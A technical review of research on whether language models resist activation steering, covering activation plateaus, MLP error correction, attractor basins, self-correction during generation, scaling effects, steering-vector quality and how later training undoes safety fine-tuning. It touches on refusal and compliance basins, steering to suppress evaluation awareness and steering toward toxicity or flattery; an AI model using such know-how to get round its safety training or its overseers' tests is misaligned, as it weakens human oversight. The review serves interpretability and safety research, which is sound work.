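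Some pairs, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that similar prompts share a plateau. That is plausible, but they divided each distance by its final value, so the line could be straight whether the total movement was small or large.

Plateaus develop during training. Randomly initialized models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. Similar curves appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

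The plateau also appears when the change has no target. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*) rotated GPT-2 Small's activations in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics, the output changed right away.

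A turn of 40 degrees corresponds to a perpendicular push 0.84 times as long as the activation. The largest usable pushes in Bhandari and Wade's experiments on answer length were 0.09 to 0.64 times as long, or turns of 5 to 33 degrees. Random pushes of that size would have done almost nothing in GPT-2 Small, whereas Bhandari and Wade's steering vectors noticeably shortened answers and then broke the text. The models and layers differ, and Bhandari and Wade steered many tokens, but the contrast suggests that plateaus protect a model much better against random changes than against steering.

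### How layers build a plateau

Finlayson and colleagues attribute error correction mainly to MLPs, partly because of a 2025 experiment by Shinkle and Heimersheim. They interpolated activations in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and recorded the result at every later layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line so that the activation did not become unusually short halfway.

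Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and made the jump between them steeper. The size of this effect depended mostly on how many layers the activations passed through, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

Small corrections can add up across layers. In a toy model, each layer replaces a blend's mixing fraction t with 3t² − 2t³, which moves the blend towards the nearer end.

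| Starting blend t | After one layer | After two layers | After four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.995 |

Each layer changes a blend of 0.45 or 0.55 only slightly, but after four layers the gap between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.48. By then, a blend of 0.30 is almost indistinguishable from a blend of 0.

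Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind of block at a time to find out which part of the layer produces the plateaus. They replaced the block's output at each step with its average over all the steps, so that it stayed constant throughout the interpolation. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention had little effect on the curves.

They also measured the MLPs' sensitivity, meaning how far the output moves when the input changes by a tiny amount. Sensitivity was low on the plateaus and spiked at the jump. More neurons also switched on or off at the jump per unit of distance the activation moved.

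### A version without LayerNorm

Normalization was an obvious possible explanation, because it controls the size of an MLP's inputs. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and Schaeffer had removed LayerNorm. That version divides each activation by a fixed number instead of by the activation's own standard deviation, so making an activation ten times as long makes the MLP's input about ten times as large.

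The curves were almost the same as in the normal model. This is the most direct test so far of whether plateaus depend on norm control, and it suggests that they don't need a normalization layer and that normalization at most adds to the effect. In the normal model, activations became shorter near the jump, and a change of the same size turns a short vector further than a long one.

Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that the LayerNorm-free model was originally trained with LayerNorm. Its MLPs may have taken over a function that LayerNorm used to perform, and a model trained without LayerNorm from the start might behave differently.

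The way Baroni and Schaeffer trained these models makes that caveat more serious. They penalized differences in size between tokens' activations, because large differences made training unstable. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's activation normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but in the version without LayerNorm it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The same thing happened in runs without the penalty. So the models learned to control the size of their activations without normalization layers.

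The test also provides little evidence about the limit that normalization puts on very strong steering. Interpolating between two natural activations never produces an extremely long one, so LayerNorm had little excess length to remove. Testing the limit would require adding increasingly long steering vectors to the LayerNorm-free model and to its fine-tuned control, which Baroni and Schaeffer also released.

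### Why overlapping features should need correction

There is a theoretical reason to expect error correction in language models. Researchers commonly assume that models use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so an active feature also produces faint false signals for others, called interference.

Interference becomes a bigger problem when a model computes with such features over many layers. If a truly active feature has the value 1 and a false signal of 0.01 doubles at each layer, the false signal reaches 1.28 after seven layers, and later layers can no longer distinguish it from an active feature.

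In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed an MLP layer that takes in features with a small amount of interference and returns the same features with less. They proved that a network of width d can handle about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, at great depth if one such layer follows every layer of computation. Without these correction layers, the errors in their construction could grow exponentially.

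A threshold that sets readings near 0 to 0 and readings near 1 to 1 would do this job and would also produce plateaus. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random push of length 1 changes the reading for a typical feature by only about 0.016, and the threshold would remove that change. A push of the same length along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1, which the threshold would not remove. The theory therefore predicts that models resist random changes more than changes along their own features.

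The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that training produces one. It assumes that features are either on or off, with few on at a time, and it leaves out attention. Hänni and colleagues call plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence for error correction.

*In search of natural features* (2026) gives preliminary evidence from the layer 6 MLP of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. It scores each direction by how much more the MLP amplifies a strong signal than a weak one. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than ordinary activations. But searches that started from ordinary activations and moved toward higher scores always ended at one of the same four directions, linked to the word "the", spaces, the middles of words, and abstract nouns. The features that researchers usually steer with were not among these four.

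The search also found two directions in which the MLP does the opposite and dampens large signals. This could limit steering along those directions, but nobody tested it.

### Feature directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed their comparison of single directions and mixtures to test this theory. They measured the smallest push that moved the late activations past a set threshold. If x and y are the amounts of push along the two directions, each measured as a fraction of the push that direction needs on its own, the results fit the equation

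x^p + y^p = 1

The exponent p describes how the model responds to a push that combines two directions. If p = 2, the equation describes a circle, and only the total length of the push matters. If p is greater than 2, a combined push must be longer than a push along either direction alone to have the same effect.

For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture of length s contributes s/√2 along each. Putting this into the equation gives

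2 × (s/√2)^p = 1, so s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This ratio is exactly 1 when p = 2. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p is 2.4 and the ratio is 1.06, so the push for the mixture must be about 6% longer. If p were infinite, the push would have to be 41% longer.

The table gives the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B and the extra push that the formula implies.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
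|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, from matched sentences | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Directions found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

The median for contrastive directions was 2.3, a little below the average. The result held in all six models and when the researchers changed the layer, the measure of change or the source of the text. As they gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

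Heimersheim and Mendel reported that moving an activation towards another real activation affects GPT-2 more than moving it in a random direction, but Heimersheim later wrote that a poor baseline might explain much of that difference. Differences between unrelated activations are a much stricter baseline for contrastive directions, because they share the same general statistics and lack only a common concept.

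An exponent of 2 would not be enough to protect features in superposition, because the response would then be a quadratic function of the push. A quadratic function can favour at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and there are more features than dimensions.

The true exponent may be higher than 2.4, because contrastive directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4. When they used directions that only roughly matched the features (cosine similarity of about 0.8), the exponent fell to 2.3 to 2.6. Even at 3.4, an equal mixture would need a push only 15% longer.

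These results imply that later layers damp a steering vector less if it matches one of the model's features than if it blends several. If the equation also holds for larger mixtures, then at p = 2.4 an even blend of 100 equally sensitive features would need a push 47% longer than a single feature would. A steering direction that represents the behaviour badly would therefore also be damped more.

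For a good direction, the result counts against premise 2, because error correction should be weakest along the features that developers try to steer. The differences in the table are also too small to explain failed steering, since a developer can easily make a vector 6% longer. Directions differ far more in their individual sensitivity, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure of the output, but the exponent is designed to exclude those differences.

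Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that natural activations may occupy a small part of activation space. Plateaus might then come from later layers moving nearby points back into that part, rather than correcting individual features.

### Natural and artificial activations

Finlayson and colleagues studied that possibility in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle:

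x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of a natural activation x, and u is a perpendicular direction. The point is x at 0 degrees, lies along u at 90 degrees, and is opposite x at 180 degrees. Every point on the circle has the same length. The researchers sent each one through one or more layers and measured how much longer it became and how far it moved apart from its neighbours.

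Activations from real text lay in a region where layers lengthened activations moderately. In the surrounding regions, layers lengthened them much more. The researchers then made artificial activations with the same average and correlations between coordinates as the real ones. These lay in the same region, but many layers shortened them, which means those layers' updates pointed against the activations.

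This difference in growth was enough to tell natural activations from artificial ones. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random natural activation above a random artificial one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At each model's best layer, AUROC was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. It was lower at other layers, and only 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama.

As artificial activations passed through the layers, they first became shorter, then began to grow at the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues take the matching growth as a sign that the model moves artificial activations into more natural regions. Dilution may contribute to this growth, but it cannot explain why the activations first became shorter.

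When the circle passed through two natural activations, points near either one stayed relatively close together, while points in between spread apart, forming a barrier. Artificial pairs usually had no such barrier. The barrier's height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

Finlayson and colleagues call the regions on either side of a barrier "attracting basins". A region is a basin in the full sense only if later layers pull nearby activations towards its interior. But the experiment mainly measured relative spreading, and points can spread less than their surroundings without moving closer together. The results are therefore good evidence that the regions are separate, but weaker evidence that later layers pull activations into them.

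### Is there a pull?

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested more directly whether a model pulls displaced activations back. They moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a two-dimensional grid and followed them through the next layers. The activations tended to return towards their usual path after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far from it after a move at the first or last layer.

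The experiment used a single prompt and built the new activations from only two dimensions plus the average activation. Anything else specific to the prompt was missing from the start, so the return observed in two dimensions does not show that the model recovered the rest.

Hahami and colleagues also found that their steering vectors faded over later layers. They used this fading to partly explain why vectors added late in the model failed to affect its answers. This explanation is weak because a vector added late has fewer layers in which to fade. Their other explanation, that too few layers remain to process the added information, fits better.

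The forum post *there are walls in language models* (2026) reports gaps between groups of activations for different kinds of answers in Gemma 3 27B, and an abrupt change in behaviour when activations cross a gap. It describes the groups as "geometric launchpads, not dynamical attractors", meaning that they determine where a computation starts but do not pull other activations in. The evidence is informal and comes from 64 prompts at one layer, but the distinction is sound, because activations can form clusters without a mechanism that holds them there.

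### Steering as a move between basins

Finlayson and colleagues used languages to test whether steering moves activations from one basin to another. They built steering vectors from the average activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. When they varied an activation along the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions, they found one basin for each language. The English basin was the largest, and English is the main language of the training text.

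The basins matched the model's behaviour. As the researchers moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the most probable next token changed from English to Chinese.

If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed strength will push some tokens too far and others not far enough. The researchers' adaptive method searches along the steering direction for another basin for each token, then moves the activation to the point in that basin where neighbouring points spread least. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the method applies no steering. In these cases, the output is often already in Chinese.

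They tuned the competing fixed strength on Wikipedia and then tested all the methods on 10,000 tokens of other web text.

| How they set the steering strength | Next token not Chinese | Next token Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector, untuned | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive, based on basins | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 3.9% | 82.4% |

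The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Ordinary tuning produced most of the improvement. The adaptive method closed about 37% of the remaining gap between the best fixed strength and the best possible choice. On held-out Wikipedia text, it closed only about 9%, reducing non-Chinese tokens from 11.2% to 10.6%. Knowing where the basins are seems to help most when a tuned strength transfers poorly to new text.

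The improvement does not prove that the basins are responsible, because Finlayson and colleagues did not compare their method with a simpler way of adjusting the strength for each token, such as making it a fixed fraction of the activation's length.

The last row of the table bears most directly on the broad hypothesis. With the right strength for each token, only 3.9% of next tokens stayed non-Chinese, and these were mainly unfinished words. A suitable push therefore almost always overcomes any resistance from the English basin. For this behaviour, basins make the strength harder to choose but do not prevent steering, so premise 3 fails.

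### Resisting a push or holding it in place

Basins could weaken or strengthen a push, depending on whether it crosses the boundary between them. In the toy example, four layers reduce a blend of 0.45, just short of the boundary, to 0.26, but increase a blend of 0.55, just past it, to 0.74.

A basin pulls a steered activation back towards its old state only if the push is too weak to move it into another basin. Once the activation has crossed, later layers have no record of where it was before steering, so any correction they make moves it towards the interior of the new basin.

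Basins may also explain saturation, in addition to the normalization ceiling. Once steering has moved an activation well into the target basin, increasing the strength further changes little. In the toy example, raising the blend from 0.70 to 0.90 adds only 0.005 after four layers. As strength increases, steering would do little at first, then take effect quickly, then level off.

A curve of that shape does not prove that basins are the cause, because probabilities alone can produce it. Evidence for basins would have to include the late activations themselves levelling off. No single pattern fits every behaviour, either. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, only one of five traits, eagerness to use tools, looked like a move between basins. For that trait, intermediate steering strengths made the model worse, and high strengths produced a stable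 new behaviour.

Basins do not obviously explain why strong steering ruins text either. Finlayson and colleagues found that spreading in random directions was strongest at about 90 degrees from a natural activation, whereas Bhandari and Wade's models collapsed after turns of 5 to 33 degrees. Those turns could have taken activations out of the natural region only if its edge were much closer in the steered direction than in random ones.

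Weakening the basins to see whether steering improves would be more conclusive, but it is hard to do without also interfering with steering. Freezing the MLPs removes plateaus, but steering also works partly through the MLPs, as Cheng and colleagues found for refusal. A useful test would need to flatten the response to small pushes without removing the response to large ones.

Finlayson and colleagues also found basins for refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the model refused a harmful request, many of its activations lay in a deep refusal basin, with a shallower basin in the direction of compliance. This would fit the idea that safety fine-tuning leaves the old behaviour easy to recover. But they did not examine the model before safety fine-tuning or train it further, so the result does not test premise 4.

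In one example, researchers asked a model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and most of its later, unsteered activations also lay in the refusal basin. The basin may have held the change in place, but a simpler explanation is that once an answer begins like a refusal, the most natural continuation is to keep refusing. Giving an unsteered model the same first token would show how much of the effect comes from the text alone.

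## Recovery from steering while the model writes

Recovery happens over the course of an answer, when a model processes the off-topic text it has already written and starts again, whereas normalization, compensating heads and basins all act within a single forward pass.

McKenzie and colleagues call this recovery endogenous steering resistance. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the boost was still active. The steering still had some effect, since the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

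### How often models recover

The researchers used 38 everyday requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. They picked sparse autoencoder features at random, excluding those that the request activates and those with abstract labels. They added the chosen feature's direction at one layer for every token of the answer.

Features differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers searched for the steering strength at which first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the attempts and split an answer into separate attempts only where the text explicitly started over. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

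| Condition | Answers that restarted | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Four smaller models, steered | 1.2% or less | under 1% |
| Unsteered models (7,892 answers) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered, 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered, 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered, with an instruction to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% |

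Four other judge models also found the most recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B. Steering with vectors built from Wikipedia article titles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so recovery does not depend on sparse autoencoders. Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated steering strength. Weaker steering had little effect on the answer, and stronger steering produced repetitive text.

The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2) may not be due to size, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The researchers also steered the 70B model at an earlier layer, 41% of the way through the model compared with 48% to 62% in the others, after finding that this layer gave clearer recoveries. This left more layers to respond to the steering.

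The researchers found the 26 features by comparing the model's activations on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Switching off the features cut restarts by a quarter. On 20 new questions, the researchers report that recoveries fell by 30% to 45%, but that range matches only the results for two subsets of the features. With all 26 switched off, recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8% of about 240 answers, a difference of three answers. Eighteen of the features were more active on off-topic text and eight on on-topic text, and switching off either group reduced recovery, so the features don't all simply detect errors.

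Prompting and fine-tuning both made models restart more often, but neither made the restarts more likely to succeed. The self-monitoring instruction, which told the model to stop and get back on track if it drifted, raised the restart rate more than fourfold, but still only about half of the restarts improved the answer. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts with the same success rate.

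### Noticing the error

A model could restart its answer because it detects the steering in its activations, or just because it reads off-topic text. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the same model restarted in only 2% to 3% of its answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

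Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart. The evidence that steering makes restarts rarer is weaker, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted 7.4% of the time, about as often as the unsteered copy did after the shortest passages. Excluding those questions does not easily explain the difference in success, which is too large.

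Models can learn to detect steering, but detecting it does not make them resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone was steering them. The best model detected steering 95.5% of the time for concepts outside the training set, with no false alarms. On a set of factual questions, the fine-tuned models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before.

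### Staying on topic

After the model restarts its answer, the steering vector still pushes every new token towards the wrong subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether recent on-topic text is enough to counter this, using 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. Steered answers with no preceding text scored 8.7 on average. Steered answers that continued from an inserted on-topic passage, as long as the model's own correction, scored 30.4. The text the model wrote after restarting scored 54.5.

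On-topic text thus accounts for about half of the gain (21.8 of 45.8 points). McKenzie and colleagues suggest the rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be stronger context than a generic passage, or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates.

Some of the difference may also come from how the answers were selected. All 447 cases were successful recoveries, so the model's own text had already scored better than its first attempt, while the other two conditions used new text not selected for success. A fairer test would keep only the first sentence of each correction, generate several new continuations under steering, and score all of them.

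Neither part of recovery, noticing the error or staying on topic afterwards, looks like the work of an architectural stabilizer. The model can notice errors when there is no steering to oppose, so noticing is a learned response to text. A component that always damps the steering vector cannot explain why the answer was off topic before the restart and mostly on topic afterwards, because the same layers processed the same vector both times. The text and the activations computed from it had changed, so any internal mechanism that helps the model stay on topic must depend on the text.

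### What the low rate implies

If nothing else changed, preventing every explicit recovery in this experiment would have made steering succeed in at most 3.8% more answers. Steering seems to have failed from the start in many more answers than that. McKenzie and colleagues say that first attempts were usually either mostly on topic or completely derailed. Since unsteered answers scored about 90 and steered first attempts averaged 26, perhaps a quarter or more of the first attempts stayed mostly on topic. Explicit recovery can't explain those attempts, because they hadn't derailed.

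The true rate of recovery could be higher, because a model can recover without mentioning it. A second scoring method, meant to catch such cases, was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that the method had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

Models probably recover less often from the kinds of steering that developers normally want. The experiment used concrete, irrelevant topics because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal. An answer steered to be shorter or more formal contains no off-topic passage to trigger a restart. Models trained to reason at length may be an exception because they often correct themselves in writing even without steering, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test any.

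### Do larger models leave less room for steering?

Steering is usable only if it is strong enough to produce the wanted behaviour and weak enough to leave the text and the model's other abilities intact. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this range of strengths narrows as models become more capable, because they recover from weak steering while strong steering still damages them. If the range closes completely, no strength works. The post mainly discusses researchers' attempts to use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that a prompt is a test.

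Its evidence is a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author had Claude build a vector from the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. Claude asked the models what type of bird a caracara is, counted the answers containing "owl" at each steering strength, and checked whether the models could still solve five simple coding problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. Two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

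A vector from one pair of words is likely to be poor, because it also includes unrelated differences between the words. Five coding problems are a crude measure of ability, since a single mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. The author suspects that false facts are unusually hard to steer towards, and that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, spare pathways would explain the resistance to steering without a stabilizer.

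Commenters on the post raised similar objections. One blamed the simple vectors. Another recommended steering more layers, and had seen no clear limit when testing a different method, which steers through the weights, on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. A third attributed resistance to self-repair, but on the one task where Gupta and colleagues measured self-repair across model sizes, it was weaker in larger models.

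More systematic studies disagree about size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about refusing dangerous requests. They summarised the largest effect of steering with the formula

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. It gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so almost the entire decline happens between 7 and 13 billion. A formula with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three declining points, so the good fit is not evidence of a scaling law.

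Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models "drowns out" the steering vector, which resembles dilution, but they did not measure what happened to the vector. They also did not test a range of strengths, so the larger models may only have needed stronger steering.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, varied the steering strength. They steered OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four faults, such as toxicity and flattery, using four ways of building the vector. They scored each combination of fault and method on how well it produced the fault while keeping the text coherent and varied. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations and the larger one in 2. However, they used the same ten strengths for both models, which may have suited one model better.

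Tool choice shows the opposite trend in the same Gemma 3 family as the owl test. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models from one software tool to another, for example from a calendar to an email program. The success rate rose from 31% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 56%, 73% and 78% in the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They added the vector at the last layer, where raising the score of the tool's first token worked at least as well. No later layers could counteract the vector, so the result doesn't show that larger models resist steering less. With a set of real airline tools, success did not rise consistently with model size.

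In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) also found that larger Pythia models were somewhat easier to steer. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no further gain after 2.8 billion.

These results do not support a general rule that larger models are harder to steer. Testing that rule would require tuning both the layer and the strength for each model size and then comparing the usable ranges, which none of the studies did. It would also require better vectors than those used in the owl test, because a bad vector can leave no usable range in a model of any size.

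### Examples that point in different directions

The main alternative explanation for recovery, besides a stabilizing mechanism, is that the steering vector was poor to begin with. If the activation differences between the paired examples used to build the vector point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged, and the average represents none of them well.

The length of the average reveals how much they cancel. Call the differences Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, and their average v. The average of the dot products Δᵢ · v is v · v, or ‖v‖². If every difference has length L and their average cosine similarity with v is c, the same quantity equals cL‖v‖. Therefore

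‖v‖ = cL

With perfect agreement, c is 1 and the vector is as long as the individual differences. If c is 0.25, the vector is a quarter as long.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. In the easiest sets to steer, individual differences were about twice as long as their average vector, and in the hardest they were more than four times as long. By the formula, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively, although real differences vary in length.

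Among the 36 sets, those with closer agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along the steering direction. Most sets needed about 150 example pairs to give a stable vector, whereas the owl test used a single pair.

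These measurements favour the rival explanation. Braun recorded the activations in an unsteered model, at the layer where the steering vector would later be added, so the disagreement cannot have come from later layers reacting to the steering.

Better agreement does not necessarily improve steering, though. Braun tried seven types of prompt for building the vectors. Adding explicit instructions and worked examples made the differences agree more closely, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type were generally hard to steer with all of them. Disagreement therefore probably reflects how the model represents a behaviour, and cleaner examples will not necessarily fix it.

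The results may also not apply in other settings. Braun measured changes in the scores of multiple-choice answers in one older model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no useful link between separation and steering across 50 behaviours.

### Behaviours that one direction does not capture

A model may represent a concept in a form that adding a vector cannot easily change. Billa tested this by applying the model's final normalization and output matrix to activations from earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. The share of prompts for which this gives the right next token measures how directly the model could output the concept from that layer.

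Across 24 pairs of simple concepts in five models, this measure predicted the largest steering effect well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 (1 means identical order). In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 77 percentage points, but typically changed the probability of concepts linked to odd and even numbers by less than one point. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover the right answer for most prompts, but the output matrix recovered none, and steering had no effect until later layers.

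Part of this correlation comes from Billa's measure of success, the probability of a single output token, which depends on the same output matrix. Later layers could also have caused the failure at layer 15 by damping the vector, but Billa did not track it through them. The pattern is different again for refusal, which Ali and colleagues found they could steer best about 40% of the way through the model.

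Steering along a single direction has other limits in longer texts. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tuned the layer and strength for each preference, requiring the text to stay coherent on average. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone were among the easiest preferences to steer in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the hardest.

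Rhyme is a clear example of the problem because it depends on the ends of lines and on earlier words, whereas the steering vector pushes every token the same way. Methods that set the strength token by token, such as basin-aware steering, could vary the size of the push but not its direction.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors on short general questions. When they used the same vectors for summaries and emails, many preferences became much weaker, particularly in summaries. A few became stronger, including the preference for a tweet's style. A stabilizer that weakens all steering would not produce this pattern. One that responds to particular directions might, but its response would also have to depend on the task.

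Combining preferences weakened them further. With two vectors, the average score for each preference fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on how the researchers combined them. Part of the drop occurs because one method averages vectors of length 1 and multiplies the result by a fixed strength, so each of four vectors gets only a quarter of that strength. If the four are perpendicular, their combined push is half as strong as a single vector's. This weaker push probably explains why the text became more coherent as the researchers added vectors with this method. Methods that applied the vectors at full strength sometimes kept more of each preference but made the text less coherent.

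Successful steering does not prove that a vector represents the intended behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a task's vector with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and the four others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task's vector scored 0.54, while three vectors built for other purposes scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector scored 0.18, so vector length alone does not explain the higher scores.

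If poor vectors cause many failures, better vectors should help even when the rest of the model stays the same. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 control methods on two models and found that steering methods with trained interventions tended to balance effect and side effects better than those without. But no steering method had a stronger effect than an instruction in the prompt without also causing more side effects.

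## Why later training undoes safety fine-tuning

Later training can undo safety fine-tuning only by changing weights, so a stabilizer matters here only if it affects how weights change. Normalization does this by making the length of some weight vectors irrelevant to the model's output, which makes training change long vectors more slowly than short ones.

### How normalization slows training

Take a weight vector w, or a whole matrix treated as one long vector, whose output goes straight into a normalization layer. Doubling w doubles that output, and normalization removes the factor of two. For any positive number c, then,

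loss(cw) = loss(w)

Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, call such weights scale-invariant. Lengthening or shortening w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient, which points the way the loss rises fastest, must be perpendicular to w. Differentiating both sides with respect to w also shows that the gradient shrinks as the vector grows:

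∇loss(cw) = ∇loss(w) / c

Since only the direction of w matters, what counts in training is how far each step turns it. Plain gradient descent moves w by the learning rate η times the gradient. Let G be the length of the gradient when w has length 1. At length ‖w‖ the gradient has length G/‖w‖, so the step has length ηG/‖w‖. A short perpendicular step turns the vector by its own length divided by the vector's length, which gives

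turn per step ≈ ηG / ‖w‖²

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. This cancels the gradient's dependence on ‖w‖, so the step length depends mainly on η, and the turn is proportional to η/‖w‖. Van Laarhoven (2017) derived both results in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. In the table's example, both methods take a step of length 0.2 when w has length 10.

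| Length of w | Turn per step, gradient descent | Turn per step, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15° | 1.15° |
| 20 | 0.29° | 0.57° |
| 40 | 0.07° | 0.29° |

By Pythagoras' theorem, perpendicular steps also lengthen the weight vector. Without weight decay, scale-invariant weights therefore keep growing under gradient descent, and their direction changes more and more slowly. Arora and colleagues proved that this slowdown lets training converge at any fixed learning rate for these weights.

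Weight decay counteracts the growth in the weights' length. For plain gradient descent, van Laarhoven calculated that growth and decay balance when the length is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Stronger decay speeds up learning because it keeps the weights shorter, and shorter weights change direction faster. In van Laarhoven's tests on a small image classifier, settings with the same calculated rate of turning gave roughly the same error.

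### Which weights in a transformer this covers

Few transformer weights are exactly scale-invariant. The clearest cases are the query and key matrices in models that normalize queries and keys before comparing them, as Qwen3 does (QK-Norm). *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that weight decay then directly changes only the length of these matrices, not their direction.

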